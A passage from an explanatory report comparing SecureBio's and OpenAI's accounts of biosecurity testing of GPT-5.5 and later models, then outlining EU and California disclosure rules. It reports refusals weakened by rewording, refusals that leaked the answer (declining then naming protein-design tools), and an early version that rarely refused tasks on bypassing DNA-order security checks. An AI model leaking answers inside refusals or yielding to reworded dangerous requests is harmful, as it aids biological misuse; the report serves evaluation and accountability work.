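Outside evaluators sometimes publish their own account of a test that the developer also describes. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to examine two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It published its findings, and OpenAI summarised them in its system card.

The two accounts agree, in places almost word for word, about what the model could do. Both say it was the best or among the best on SecureBio's knowledge tests and outscored all the human experts. Both report SecureBio's conclusion that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

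OpenAI and SecureBio disagree about safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the versions SecureBio tested had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model. SecureBio called their behaviour "consistent with" that of earlier models such as GPT-5.4. It also found that they refused harmful prompts less often than GPT-5.4 did, but drew no conclusion from this because GPT-5.4's filters had been on during testing.

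OpenAI's summary also omits some unflattering details. SecureBio found that rewording a request could weaken a refusal, and that some refusals contained part of the answer. In one case, the model declined to recommend a protein-design tool and then named several suitable ones. Neither organisation explains why the accounts differ. OpenAI may have been summarising an earlier or fuller version of the findings. Readers could notice the difference only because SecureBio published its own report.

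Even where both accounts are accurate, the choice of comparison affects the impression they give. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on its tests. OpenAI reported that the model fell short of the experts on two other tests, but it used a "consensus" expert score, which is usually harder to beat than an individual's. If five experts each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. A model that scores 64% would outscore each expert but fall short of their majority vote.

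An outside evaluator can also get a problem fixed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with its external filters off, that rarely refused a task about bypassing the security checks on DNA orders. SecureBio sent preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December. This sequence fits the Forum's advice to keep a weakness private until someone has fixed it.

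SecureBio says it kept control of its methods when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and its summary includes results that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out. According to SecureBio, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio follows assessment rules meant to protect its independence.

SecureBio's separate report does not reproduce the score. SecureBio wrote the questions, holds the answer key and marks the replies, so an error in the key would appear in both its account and the developer's. The report does provide a check on how the developer presents the results. Readers got less information about another outside test of GPT-5.5, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's card says the testing found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security, but gives no scores and doesn't describe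 the scenarios. This is why STREAM asks for a statement from the outside body itself.

### What the law requires developers to publish

Two sets of rules now determine much of what developers disclose. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, must send the EU's AI Office a full report on each such model. They must also publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

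The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the company's safeguards in general terms. The company can leave out anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. That report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. European regulators, but not the public, are therefore entitled to the kind of sample that was missing from all three of the 2025 reports.

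The strictest disclosure rules in California's SB 53, a binding law signed in September 2025, apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new model of this size, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

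Companies can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish test questions, so SecureBio and other makers of private tests can keep theirs secret. Both also let a company withhold commercially sensitive details, which could include the prompts and techniques behind a low score. California requires a company to say how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require it to use any. California's law also doesn't require anyone independent to confirm that a redaction was justified, whereas STREAM requires this before giving credit for a detail the public can't see.
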